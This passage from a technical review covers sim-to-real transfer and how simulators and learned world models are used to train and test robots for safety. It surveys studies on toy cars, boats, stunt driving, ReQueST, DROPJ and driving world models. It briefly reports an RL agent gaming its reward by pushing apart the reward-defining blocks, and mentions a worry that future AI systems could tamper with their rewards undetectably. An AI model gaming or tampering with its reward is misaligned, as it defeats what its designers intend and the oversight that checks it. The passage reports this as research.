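| Fully simulated | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Real motion, simulated sensing | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 | not run |
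| Real motion, real sensing with virtual obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Fully real | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Making only the motion real did little to bring the failures closer to reality. The single network still failed every run on the hard layout, and the modular system failed twice, but at a different obstacle and stretch of track from its real failures. Once the sensing was real too, the failure counts matched reality in every column, and the modular system's collisions happened at the same place as in reality. The unfamiliar room is the most worrying case for safety because the network left the track in every real run there, and nothing in the full-simulation results indicated that it would.

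The simulated car's motion was inaccurate when it played back fixed commands. Given the same throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car's left turns also had a radius 45% too small. When the car instead steered towards a series of waypoints, feedback let it correct most of this error as it went. The simulated and real paths then differed by only 7 to 13 centimetres on most routes, and by 38 centimetres on sharp turns.

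Nothing compensated for the error in sensing. Simulated depth readings were off by about 10 centimetres on average, and the largest errors were typically about a metre. Blending virtual obstacles into real readings reduced the average error to about 3 or 4 centimetres. On an image similarity index where identical images score 1, fully simulated camera images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and blended images scored 0.93.

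*NeuronsGym* (2023) supports this. It tested a navigation simulator without its lidar model, without its robot-motion model, and without either, and found that both models helped transfer but the lidar model helped more. Without them, policies could do better in simulation but much worse in reality.

### When motion matters more

For a boat that collects floating bottles, it would have been a mistake to spend the whole budget on sensor fidelity, as an engineer might decide to do after seeing these results.

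Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a policy in simulation to steer a small catamaran over a target using two thrusters. They then tested it in a second simulator and on real water under the same 14 conditions, with 15 targets per condition, for 210 trials in each setting.

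The boat's built-in controller limits how quickly the thrust can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. A policy trained without this limit hit 11 of 15 targets on its first pass in the field, compared with 15 of 15 for the policy trained with it. It also turned more than each approach required, by 123 degrees compared with about 10. A delay of a tenth of a second in the boat's position estimate was harmless by itself, but combined with the missing thrust limit it reduced first-pass hits to 9 of 15.

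Errors in sensing had almost no effect. The researchers shifted the target's position in the camera image by up to 50 pixels, although real detection errors were within about 10. The boat still hit every target, and was off by 4 centimetres on average. Geometry explains much of this, because the same pixel error misplaces the target less as the boat gets closer, where accuracy matters. A 10-pixel error can put the target about a metre out of place when it is six metres away, but less than 10 centimetres out within two metres.

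This result covers only slightly wrong readings, not missing ones, because Batista and colleagues calculated where the target would appear and added noise instead of rendering camera images. In later trials with the real camera, glare and low contrast caused missed detections. There were also no obstacles, and the worst outcome was an uncollected bottle. The swinging would be a safety problem near a jetty or a swimmer, but the study didn't test that.

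Accurate physics also matters when the robot touches objects. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a marked position. To control the gap between simulation and reality exactly, they used one simulator in place of reality and a cruder one to supply extra training data, then varied the differences between them one at a time. The policy performed 15.5% better with no physics mismatch than with the smallest mismatch they tested.

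Removing the visual difference while the physics still differed made the policy slightly worse. The same push has different results in the two simulators, and once the images were identical, they no longer indicated which result to expect. Performance recovered when the researchers gave the policy a label for the simulator it was in. When the physics matched, perfect rendering improved performance. This effect is specific to policies that train on both kinds of data, but it shows that the value of improving one part of a simulator can depend on another part.

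For stunt driving, the simulator's motion needs the highest fidelity. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compares accepted runs of a J-turn in the CARLA simulator with two runs by a real Mini Cooper. In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. It could be a last resort for avoiding a crash.

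| | Simulated average | Real run 1 | Real run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 17.0 | 1.55 | 4.88 |
| Peak roll | 0.25° | 2.63° | 1.94° |

The simulated change of heading matched the real one well. The simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and the simulated roll was about a tenth of the real roll. The real runs were slower, which would explain some of the difference in acceleration but not the difference in roll, because a slower car should lean less. The simulated acceleration is also implausible, at nearly twice what a tyre could sustain on dry asphalt with the friction setting used. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

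Two real runs are a very small sample, but they show how the mismatch could affect a safety budget. If the designers had set a roll limit of 1.5 degrees (an invented figure), the average simulated run would have reached only a sixth of it, while both real runs would have exceeded it.

### Why the answers differ

These studies seem to disagree about sensing and motion because they tested policies that rely on different things. Whether a part of the simulator needs high fidelity depends on whether anything corrects an error before it does harm.

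The toy car's errors in motion were large, but they rarely built up because its controller kept comparing the car's position with the next waypoint. The car had no such check on its obstacle detector. An obstacle just after a bend came into view late, and if the detector missed it for a moment, the car had no time to recover. The boat was more sensitive to errors in motion than in sensing. It received a new target position twice a second, each more accurate than the last, so noise in any one of them hardly mattered. But its thruster took two seconds to reverse, so every correction came late and the next one had to undo it.

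The stunt controller has the least protection against errors. It follows a schedule of five phases with fixed commands, switching phases when the car reaches a certain speed or angle, rather than choosing a new command at each moment. If it switches too late, nothing later in the manoeuvre can undo the mistake. Spot is near the other extreme, because the manufacturer's controller handles the legs and the policy only chooses a direction and speed. Truong and colleagues say that their result depends on such a controller, and that walking controllers and dexterous manipulation still need detailed physics.

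The kind of error matters as well as its size. Random noise tends to average out over several readings, but a constant bias doesn't, and neither does a sensor failure that always happens in the same place. When afternoon sun blinds the delivery robot's depth camera at the top step, more readings don't help. The robot's braking is a danger only if it detects the edge too late to stop in time. So the staircase resembles the toy car's problem more than the boat's, though this is an untested guess.

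### Ranking the parts by their effect on safety

Batista and colleagues warn against generalising from their finding about actuators. They recommend that others instead use their method of isolating the sources of error, ranking them by how strongly each affects the policy, and improving the simulator where the effect is greatest. For safety, the effect to measure is the change in violations.

The engineers start with a list of suspected errors and a rough size for each. An easy way to get both is to send the same commands to the robot and the simulator in an empty space and compare the recordings. Truong and colleagues measured how far Spot's velocity differed from the commanded velocity using 6,000 samples from an empty room. At one second per sample, that would take under two hours of robot time. Such comparisons also reveal errors that nobody listed. The boat's thrust limit was inside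 a proprietary controller, and the researchers found it by probing the signal sent to the motors.

Next they build a reference simulator that includes at least a crude version of every effect on the list. It doesn't have to be good. To find out whether lost depth readings matter, it is enough to delete patches of readings near edges, which might take an afternoon. They train one policy, π₀, in the reference simulator. For each effect i, they train another policy, πᵢ, in a copy with that effect left out. Then they run all the policies in the reference simulator and calculate

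$$S_i = C(\pi_i) - C(\pi_0)$$

C is again the average cost, here in falls per delivery, so Sᵢ is the number of extra falls per delivery that come from training without effect i. Dividing Sᵢ by the expense of modelling effect i properly shows which effects to spend on first.

A quicker version is to train only one policy and then disturb the simulator it runs in. Batista and colleagues did this for most of their conditions and retrained only for the thrust limit. This method shows which disturbances an existing policy can't tolerate, but it may exaggerate how much fidelity is needed, since a policy trained with the disturbance might have learned to handle it. When training takes five or ten minutes, as it did for the Go2 and the boat, there is little reason not to retrain.

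Removing effects one at a time from a detailed simulator is a better way to find out which ones matter than adding them one at a time to a crude simulator. Qian and colleagues tested all eight combinations of their three changes. Adding any one of them to the baseline changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so engineers who tested them only that way would have rejected all three. Removing any one from the complete version lowered the success rate by 5.7 to 9.3 points.

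Testing each setting separately can miss effects that depend on combinations. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran their stunt controller under 1,152 combinations of weather, starting conditions and switching points. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% in the conditions it was developed in, but it passed only 16.9% of these trials. Ending the spin later helped when the car started it at 10 metres per second, but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 metres per second. A full grid requires many trials, but the researchers found that a search that started with the extreme settings and then narrowed in on the boundary between passes and failures would have found 181 of the 195 passes in 631 trials, missing two small pockets. For a simulator with a dozen suspected errors, a reasonable compromise is to test each one separately and then test the worst few in pairs.

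The ranking also depends on how success is scored. Under the looser score built into CARLA's trials, one combination of switching points ranked best, at 54.2%. But with those settings the car never completed the turn under control, and reached the required heading only by coasting afterwards. *Physical AI* calls this an objective gap, meaning that success in the simulator isn't success in reality, and treats it separately from errors in motion or sensing because better physics or rendering won't fix it. The same is true of what it calls a distribution gap, where training leaves out situations that the robot will meet. For example, more realistic camera images won't prepare a robot for stairs if the simulated building has none.

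The method is harder to apply to learned world models, including the video models some developers use to test policies, because these models usually have no separate settings for friction or sensor noise.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers suspect four errors in their training simulator. For each one, they train a policy with that effect left out or modelled wrongly, then run it for 100,000 deliveries in the reference simulator. The safety limit is one fall per 10,000 deliveries, or 10 falls per policy in this test. All the figures are made up.

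| Error left in during training | Deliveries completed | Falls in 100,000 | Days to model properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 5 | – |
| Generic wall and carpet textures | 93.5% | 6 | 20 |
| Floor 20% too grippy | 97.9% | 11 | 3 |
| No brake delay | 97.8% | 25 | 2 |
| No lost depth readings at the stairs | 97.9% | 185 | 5 |
| No brake delay and no lost readings | 97.7% | 420 | 7 |

Modelling the lost depth readings takes five days and prevents 180 falls, or 36 per day of work. Modelling the brake delay prevents 10 per day of work. Spending 20 days on textures would prevent about one fall, and a difference between 5 and 6 is well within chance. Engineers who looked only at completed deliveries would choose the textures, because that work would stop the robot getting lost in corridors.

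On its own, the error in lost readings adds 180 falls and the error in brake delay adds 20. A policy trained with both has 415 extra falls, more than twice the sum, because it notices the edge late and then also stops late. The engineers should therefore fix both errors, even though the brake delay has a small effect by itself.

It is less clear whether floor grip needs high fidelity. Eleven falls would exceed the budget, but with counts this small, a gap of six could easily be due to chance. Running another million simulated deliveries with each policy would settle the question and would probably cost less than the three days of modelling.

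After the improvements, the engineers need to repeat the ranking with the new policy. A robot that has learned to keep two metres from the stairs may no longer depend on its brakes there, but it might pass close enough to a glass door on the other side of the corridor for reflections to matter.

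## Building the simulator from recordings of safe behaviour

A world model has no separate brake setting to correct. If careful operators made the recordings it was trained on, none of them shows the delivery robot falling down the stairs. Researchers have used ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) to test directly whether an agent can learn to avoid the fall without such recordings.

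Alongside the world model, ReQueST trains a reward model, which predicts how a person would score what the agent sees.

### The first version

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, an algorithm for an agent that doesn't initially know how its surroundings work, what its user wants or which states are unsafe. The user knows what they want and which states are unsafe, but has limited time for questions. The algorithm therefore generates short hypothetical scenes, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels.

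To choose a scene τ, the algorithm searches for the one that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here p(τ) is how likely the scene is according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. J(τ) measures how useful the user's answer would be. The algorithm uses four versions of J in turn, which favour:

- scenes on which the four networks disagree
- scenes with the highest predicted reward, because some of these will be mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit
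- scenes with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- scenes unlike any that the user has already labelled.

In a driving video game, leaving out the lowest-reward scenes hurt the agent most. Cars rarely leave the road in that game unless the algorithm searches for scenes in which they do.

The study's clearest safety result comes from a simpler task, in which a dot must cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The dot starts far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison agents, whose users could label only places the dot had visited, failed 75% of the time.

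However, this result is weak evidence about simulators built from recordings of safe behaviour. The researchers wrote the dot's rules of motion by hand, and the algorithm could get a label from a program for any position in the square, even one the dot could not reach. In the driving game, the world model learned from images, but these came from random driving, which can include accidents.

### ReQueST in three dimensions

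Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, used people instead of the random driving and programmed labels. Their agent walks around a platform in a three-dimensional game, sees through a first-person camera and eats apples by getting close to them. Two apples are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The platform has no walls, and falling off counts as a safety violation and ends the episode. The platform comes in three sizes, and the edge is harder to avoid on the smaller ones.

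Contractors first explored the platform using a keyboard. They were told to avoid falling but otherwise to be as thorough as possible, which meant visiting the edges as well as the middle, looking at things from many angles and sometimes ignoring the apples.

The researchers then trained a world model on the recordings, with a network that turns each predicted latent state back into an image. Training compared the predicted pixels with the recorded ones up to 150 steps ahead, so the model had to stay accurate beyond the next frame.

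Next, a contractor scored scenes that the world model had generated. The first 500 clips showed the results of random actions. Under each clip, the contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to the minimum if the agent got too close to the edge. The instructions described the edge as "all or nothing", with no mildly negative scores. The reward model learned from these curves to predict a score from a single image.

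A reward model trained on random clips will have gaps, so the researchers searched for them. An algorithm adjusted the agent's actions to produce 100 clips with the highest possible predicted reward and 100 with the lowest. If a clip with high predicted reward showed the agent doing something useless or dangerous, the contractor's new curve corrected the error. The researchers then retrained the reward model on all 700 curves.

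Finally, the agent entered the environment itself. It had no trained policy network and chose its actions by model predictive control. This meant using the world model to predict the results of 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carrying out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the best predicted score, and then planning again.

### The cost in people's time

| Stage | Data | People | Working time |
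|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the platform | 15,000 episodes, about 10 million frames | 20 | 160 hours |
| Scoring clips of random actions | 500 clips | 1 | 8 hours |
| Scoring the highest- and lowest-rated clips | 200 clips | 1 | 2 hours |

Ten million frames is about 46 hours of footage at 60 frames a second, the rate implied by 900-frame episodes that last about 15 seconds. Each hour of footage took the contractors about three and a half hours of work. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors spent whole episodes standing idle or walking in a straight line. Training each world model then took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

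The 10-hour figure for scoring may be an underestimate. At the 90 seconds per clip that the researchers quote, scoring 700 clips would take 17.5 hours, but either figure is much less than 160 hours.

A simulator built from recordings needs a lot of data mainly because it has to learn everything from pixels. For the Go2 robot, 44 minutes of training recordings were enough because its engineers already had a simulator and used the recordings to correct it.

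To find out how much data the method needs, Rahtz and colleagues trained world models on different numbers of automatically generated episodes of random actions, up to 100,000. Prediction error fell smoothly, roughly following a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by a similar proportion. The gains seemed to level off near 100,000 episodes. Even the largest model produced some blurred images, and the researchers suspected that the network's design had become the limit. The agent stopped improving once the reward model had been trained on about 250 scored clips, so fewer than half of the 700 would probably have been enough.

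These tests measured errors in predicted images and the number of apples eaten. Neither shows how many falls another hour of recording would prevent, which someone with a safety budget needs to know.

### Fewer falls and fewer apples

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent practised on the platform itself, gaining a point for each apple and losing one for each fall. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling.

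Across the platform sizes, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than R2D2. All of its falls during training were mistakes contractors made while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the R2D2 agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one, and it fell in about half of its episodes, so the task was not trivially safe.

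R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because it treats a fall as no worse than missing an apple. The researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10 points for falling, but R2D2 then failed to learn the task. They did not compare ReQueST with an algorithm that has a separate safety budget, which might have fallen less often than R2D2.

The contractors' mistakes also put some falls in the world model's training data. To check whether these falls were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a violation and repeated the whole process, with a new world model, newly scored clips and new reward models. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is the best evidence that an agent can learn to avoid an accident from a simulator whose training data contains no examples of one.

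The same result held in a second environment, where the danger was touching either of two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the environment's reward, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. R2D2's agent learned to do this and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent instead used rewards from the reward model, which it could not change by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent able to do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were close to its route.

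### How a near-miss can teach a danger

The filtered recordings contained no falls, but they did contain close views of the edge, because the contractors had instructions to go there. The world model could therefore predict how the picture changes as the agent walks towards the edge. The person scoring the clips gave the minimum score to any clip that showed the agent too close. When the agent later considers walking towards the edge, the predicted images show the edge getting close, so the plan scores badly without the world model having to predict a fall.

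This works because every route off the platform crosses a strip of floor beside the edge. If the agent stays out of the strip, it doesn't matter how badly the world model predicts what lies beyond it. The simulator needs high fidelity only as far as the strip, provided the strip is wide enough, people can recognise it and the recordings cover it.

The necessary width of the strip depends partly on the simulator. ReQueST's agent carries out 50 actions, over about 0.8 seconds, before it plans again. Suppose the delivery robot did the same while rolling at one metre a second, and needed 30 centimetres to brake (both invented figures). If its plan were wrong, it would travel 80 centimetres before it could correct the plan from a new camera image, and another 30 before it stopped, so a strip narrower than 1.1 metres might not be enough. With a more accurate simulator, the plan would seldom be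 so wrong and the strip could be narrower. The robot would then have more usable floor, which matters in a corridor two metres wide.

The argument also affects what the engineers should record. The world model would learn very little about the stairs from a thousand trips down the middle of the corridor. Somebody has to drive the robot towards the top step from several directions, sometimes in afternoon sun, and stop short each time. These recordings are safe only if the driver makes no mistakes, and the contractors made some. A rope or temporary barrier below the top step would make the job safer, but it might appear in the pictures.

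Some dangers have no such strip. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and almost immediately afterwards it can't be saved. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain. Alternatively, an agent that stays close to behaviour people scored highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed, might never try opening it. They note that this second approach would not work for the red blocks, which were on the way to the apples.

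### From a game to a robot

The "real" environment in this study was itself a program made with the Unity game engine. Its camera images were 96 by 72 pixels, about one three-hundredth as many pixels as in a full high-definition frame. The environment had no glare or missing readings.

The world model made errors even there. Apples appeared and disappeared, and in long predictions the scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. On the open platform, these errors seem to have reduced the number of apples the agent collected more than its safety, probably because the edge is much larger in the image than an apple. Small hazards may be more of a problem. If the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the world model placed them in arbitrary positions. The researchers therefore started the agent where the blocks were likely to be in view, but a robot in an office may not have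 every hazard in view when it sets off.

Another weakness was in the scoring instructions, which told contractors to give a zero to any clip too blurred to make out, the same score as a clip of empty floor. A reward model trained this way may learn to treat an unreadable image as harmless, much as the delivery robot treats missing depth readings as open floor. Giving blurred clips the minimum score would be more cautious, but if the simulator is blurry, the agent might then not go anywhere.

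Rahtz and colleagues also could not confirm that the agent was safe before releasing it. They could not test it by counting falls inside the world model, because the model's predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the environment closely enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings based on how well the resulting agents performed in the "real" environment, which they acknowledge nobody could do with a real task. The count of training violations leaves out any falls in those trials, which on a robot would have been real.

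Planning was also far too slow for a robot. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines sharing the work.

The method also depends on people being able to see the danger in a video. In the wax experiment, a person watching the colour images could not have reliably scored a pan at 73°C lower than one at 71°C. Rahtz and colleagues raise a longer-term version of this problem, in which future AI systems tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

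### Driving badly on purpose

In ReQueST, a person has to wait while the algorithm searches for informative scenes. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that generating each 50-step clip took over three minutes in a driving game. The best ReQueST agent in their tests needed 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting.

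Their own method, DROPJ, replaces the search with a person who plays the game inside the world model. The game shows a car on a winding track from above, and driving on the grass counts as a violation. The researchers trained the world model on 600 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. A person then drove in the model for a total of five minutes, exploring and deliberately leaving the track.

The algorithm cut this driving into short clips and showed them in pairs. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, the person also chose the better one, usually the one in which the car got further. Labelling the 500 pairs used for the best agent took about 66 minutes.

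DROPJ gives the two kinds of answer different weights. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training moves p towards a target, which is 1 if only the first clip is safe and 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first. For a single comparison, p reaches 0.75 when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. It can never reach 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. Staying off the grass can therefore count for much more than driving quickly. The proof Kazantzidis and colleagues offer that this puts safety first shows only that safety answers affect training more strongly than preference answers do, and it sets no limit on how often the car will leave the road.

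In the tests, the agent left the road very rarely and spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on the same kind of comparisons without the safety questions. When a second person answered all the questions, the resulting agent didn't touch the grass in ten episodes, which doesn't rule out a true rate of touching it in about one episode in four. The agent's average game score was about 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which had spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

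Kazantzidis and colleagues report no violations during DROPJ's training, but this count excludes the recordings, in which players mostly drove safely but sometimes left the road on purpose to stand in for past failures. The researchers recommend including such failures, or controlled versions of them, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

This advice appears to conflict with ReQueST's result from safe recordings alone, perhaps because the two methods need different things from the simulator. ReQueST's contractor could give the minimum score before anything went wrong, but DROPJ's player drives onto the grass, so the world model has to show what happens there. For catastrophic dangers, such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues also use near-misses instead, treating states close to the cliff as the unsafe ones.

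In their study, the car still performed almost as well and rarely left the road when the world model was trained on only 25 episodes and could barely reproduce the bends in the track. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive. Changing the colour of the grass or the road alone did little harm, but changing both together made performance much worse. The researchers think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. A poor simulator was good enough here because the danger was a large area of a single colour, which is seldom true of real dangers.

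The method also needs accurate answers about unsafe clips. In one test, the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, and the car still stayed off the grass almost entirely. When they changed answers about unsafe clips instead, the car remained somewhat safe with 10% of them wrong, but its safety collapsed beyond 15%. Two people who answered the same questions contradicted each other on only about 2% of the pairs that involved a violation, but both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the world model's images made no sense.

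In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the designers could set a separate weight for each danger. Lowering the weight on hitting cars also led to more pothole strikes, because collisions knocked the car into the potholes. The experiments all took place in a video game, and the researchers leave trials on a physical robot to future work.

### Training a camera filter in a copy of the building

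In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used recordings without accidents to reconstruct scenes instead of training a world model. They built photorealistic copies of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library with Gaussian splatting, using a single camera capture of each site, and added animated pedestrians. They tested their system on a physical robot.

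People don't have to score near-misses in such a copy, because the program has the positions of the walls and pedestrians and can calculate when the robot will hit one. The method only works for dangers that engineers can describe as geometry, so the robot would not learn about the danger of overheating wax, for example.

The researchers used the copies to train a safety filter that needs only a colour camera and the robot's speed. A teacher filter with access to the simulator's data first worked out the right corrections. It calculates a safety margin h, which takes into account how close an obstacle is and how the robot is moving relative to it, and requires that

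$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant α is positive, so the margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the margin starts positive and the rule always holds, the margin never becomes negative. When a proposed command would break the rule, the teacher substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

A student network then learned to reproduce the teacher's corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. To avoid an imitation gap, Yoo and colleagues restricted the teacher to obstacles that the camera could have shown, so it ignored any pedestrian who did not appear in the three images. Each site's training set had about 1.5 million recorded moments, all from simulation. The researchers expanded each set to 12 million examples by computing the teacher's corrections for other commands the robot might have received.

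They tested the filter with three navigation policies at each site. In the real world, they ran each combination of policy and site ten times with the filter and ten times without it, for a total of 180 runs. During these runs, five people who were not in the training data walked around as moving obstacles. The table adds up the results over all sites and policies.

| | Simulated, no filter | Simulated, with filter | Real, no filter | Real, with filter |
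|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 25.4% | 3.1% | 22 of 90 (24%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Hit a person | 21.6% | 10.8% | 29 of 90 (32%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Reached the goal | 48.9% | 74.0% | 37 of 90 (41%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |

The filter cut real collisions from 51 to 19, which means much of the safe behaviour transferred without any real-world training. But about one run in five still ended in a collision, which is too many for a robot working among people.

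With the filter on, the robot hit people about as often in reality as in simulation, but it hit fixed obstacles about three times as often in reality. It had nine such collisions in 90 real runs, compared with about three expected at the simulated rate. Chance would not easily explain the difference, although the real routes may have been harder. This is surprising because a reconstruction copies walls and furniture most directly, while the pedestrians were animations. Six of the nine collisions happened with ViNT, a general navigation policy that the researchers had not adapted to these sites.

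The researchers trained a separate filter for each site and have not shown that a filter trained at one site works at another. An office manager who installed the delivery robot would therefore need a new capture and a new filter for each building, and perhaps both again after a major refurbishment.

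## Getting rare dangers into the simulator, and what the data costs

Near-miss recordings can teach the robot about a danger only if engineers can get close to that danger. Engineers can drive the delivery robot up to the stairs whenever they want, but they can't arrange for a street to flood or for a lorry to drive the wrong way down it. If the recordings contain nothing like these events, the engineers have to add them to the simulator some other way.

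### How often a fleet meets a rare danger

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, a fleet would meet a danger that occurs once per million miles on average about 270 times. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says its cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week, which fits with Waymo's figure of over 4 million miles a week for the fleet.

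Two hundred examples spread over four times of day, three kinds of weather and five kinds of road average only about three per combination. For a danger that occurs once per 100 million miles, the same fleet would record two examples on average, with a 14% chance of recording none.

Under the calibration rule from the rice experiment, a developer needs at least 999 recorded failures to guarantee that a safety filter lets through at most one dangerous action in a thousand. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need nearly five years to meet a once-per-million-mile danger 999 times, and it would have to fail every time to record enough failures. Most developers have far fewer cars. Ten test cars that each cover 100 miles a day would take almost three years to drive a million miles.

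Accidents are rarer than dangerous situations, because a good driver keeps most of those situations from becoming accidents. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo counted 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault, or one per 39 million miles. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 93. Crashes of any kind that caused a serious injury or death occurred about 0.01 times per million miles, or about three times in total. As a fleet gets safer, its own recordings contain fewer accidents.

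Ordinary footage is cheap by comparison. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving policy that a research group trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in under a day on eight H100 graphics processors. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour (used throughout this section), 1,800 hours is 36,000 miles. A danger that occurs once per million miles has less than a 4% chance of appearing in that footage. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours, which KE:SAI thinks the company selected from more than a million hours. A million hours of driving would include about 20 encounters with such a danger.

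Training on uneventful footage can also make a policy unsafe. When little is happening, a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later very well. KE:SAI explains that a policy can learn to rely on current speed instead of what is happening on the road, and then it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

Some datasets concentrate on unusual events. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which Waymo published for researchers, has about 12 hours of video in 4,021 clips of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If the percentage refers to driving time, Waymo must have had at least 40,000 hours to choose from. A situation that takes up 0.03% of driving time is still common by the standards of a safety budget. A ten-second event that happens once per million miles takes up about one five-thousandth as much time.

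### Altering recordings and staging accidents

Engineers can edit a recording of a real street to add a pedestrian, change the weather or send another car through a red light. The simulation then has to run in a closed loop, so that if the car under test brakes, the driver behind it reacts. Waymo found that replaying the edited recording isn't enough, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car under test.

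Generative models can now redraw the whole scene instead of pasting things into it. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the driverless-car company Wayve, generates video of common and rare scenarios from several camera positions, based on a structured description. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, has cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth of what it was, but this relative figure doesn't show how many unrealistic tests still get through.

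Altering a recording works only if the engineers already know which danger to add. The addition also has to look realistic in every sensor's data. If a pedestrian appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data, which seldom happens with real pedestrians, the policy might learn to ignore people whom only one sensor detects.

Another option is to stage a harmless version of the accident, as researchers did with the hot wax and the spilled rice. This works only if the harmless version resembles the real one in whatever the policy needs to learn. A foam barrier painted like concrete can teach a car when to brake, because the approach looks much the same, but it can't teach how a crash unfolds, because foam gives way. Staging also takes a lot of labour, and some dangers, such as tornadoes, can't be staged.

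### Adding crashes from a conventional simulator

A world model trained only on successful driving tends to predict success, so it may show the car staying on the road even when the path it receives leads off the road. A bad policy could therefore look safe when tested in such a model.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, tried to correct this by combining real driving with accidents from CARLA, the hand-written driving simulator. They used three kinds of clip, each 4.9 seconds long:

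- 4 million clips cut from 1,700 hours of front-camera video, which drivers around the world had recorded. These show what roads look like, but not the exact path the car took.
- 85,000 clips of careful real driving that do include the exact path.
- 88,000 clips from CARLA, also with the path. About half of them show hazardous driving.

The hazardous clips come to about 60 hours, or 1% of the total. To make them, the researchers let a competent automatic driver control the simulated car for one second. Another program then took over for four seconds and turned off course, forced a sudden lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle to hit the car in front. The program varied the angles and speeds, and the researchers varied the weather and time of day.

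They started with CogVideoX, a general-purpose video generator, and trained it first on the worldwide footage. Then they added the other two sets and gave the model the car's future path as an input. They hid the path for half of the careful clips so the model would also learn to predict what a normal driver does next. They never hid it for the CARLA clips, because nothing in the earlier images explains a sudden swerve, and without the path the model might have learned that cars swerve at random.

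A video model can also score well in training by blending neighbouring frames, without learning much about movement. Yang and colleagues therefore trained more often on heavily corrupted frames, where blending doesn't work, and added a penalty for errors in how the picture changes between frames.

The researchers tested whether the finished ReSim model follows a given path on 540 clips from a Waymo dataset it had not trained on. A separate network estimated the car's path from the generated video, and they measured its distance from the requested path. They also used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and a reward model trained on CARLA's penalties scored the videos. The table compares ReSim with Vista, an earlier driving world model.

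| | Error in following a careful path | Driving score of the chosen plans |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without the CARLA clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video, or a perfect choice | 0.58 | 94.2 |

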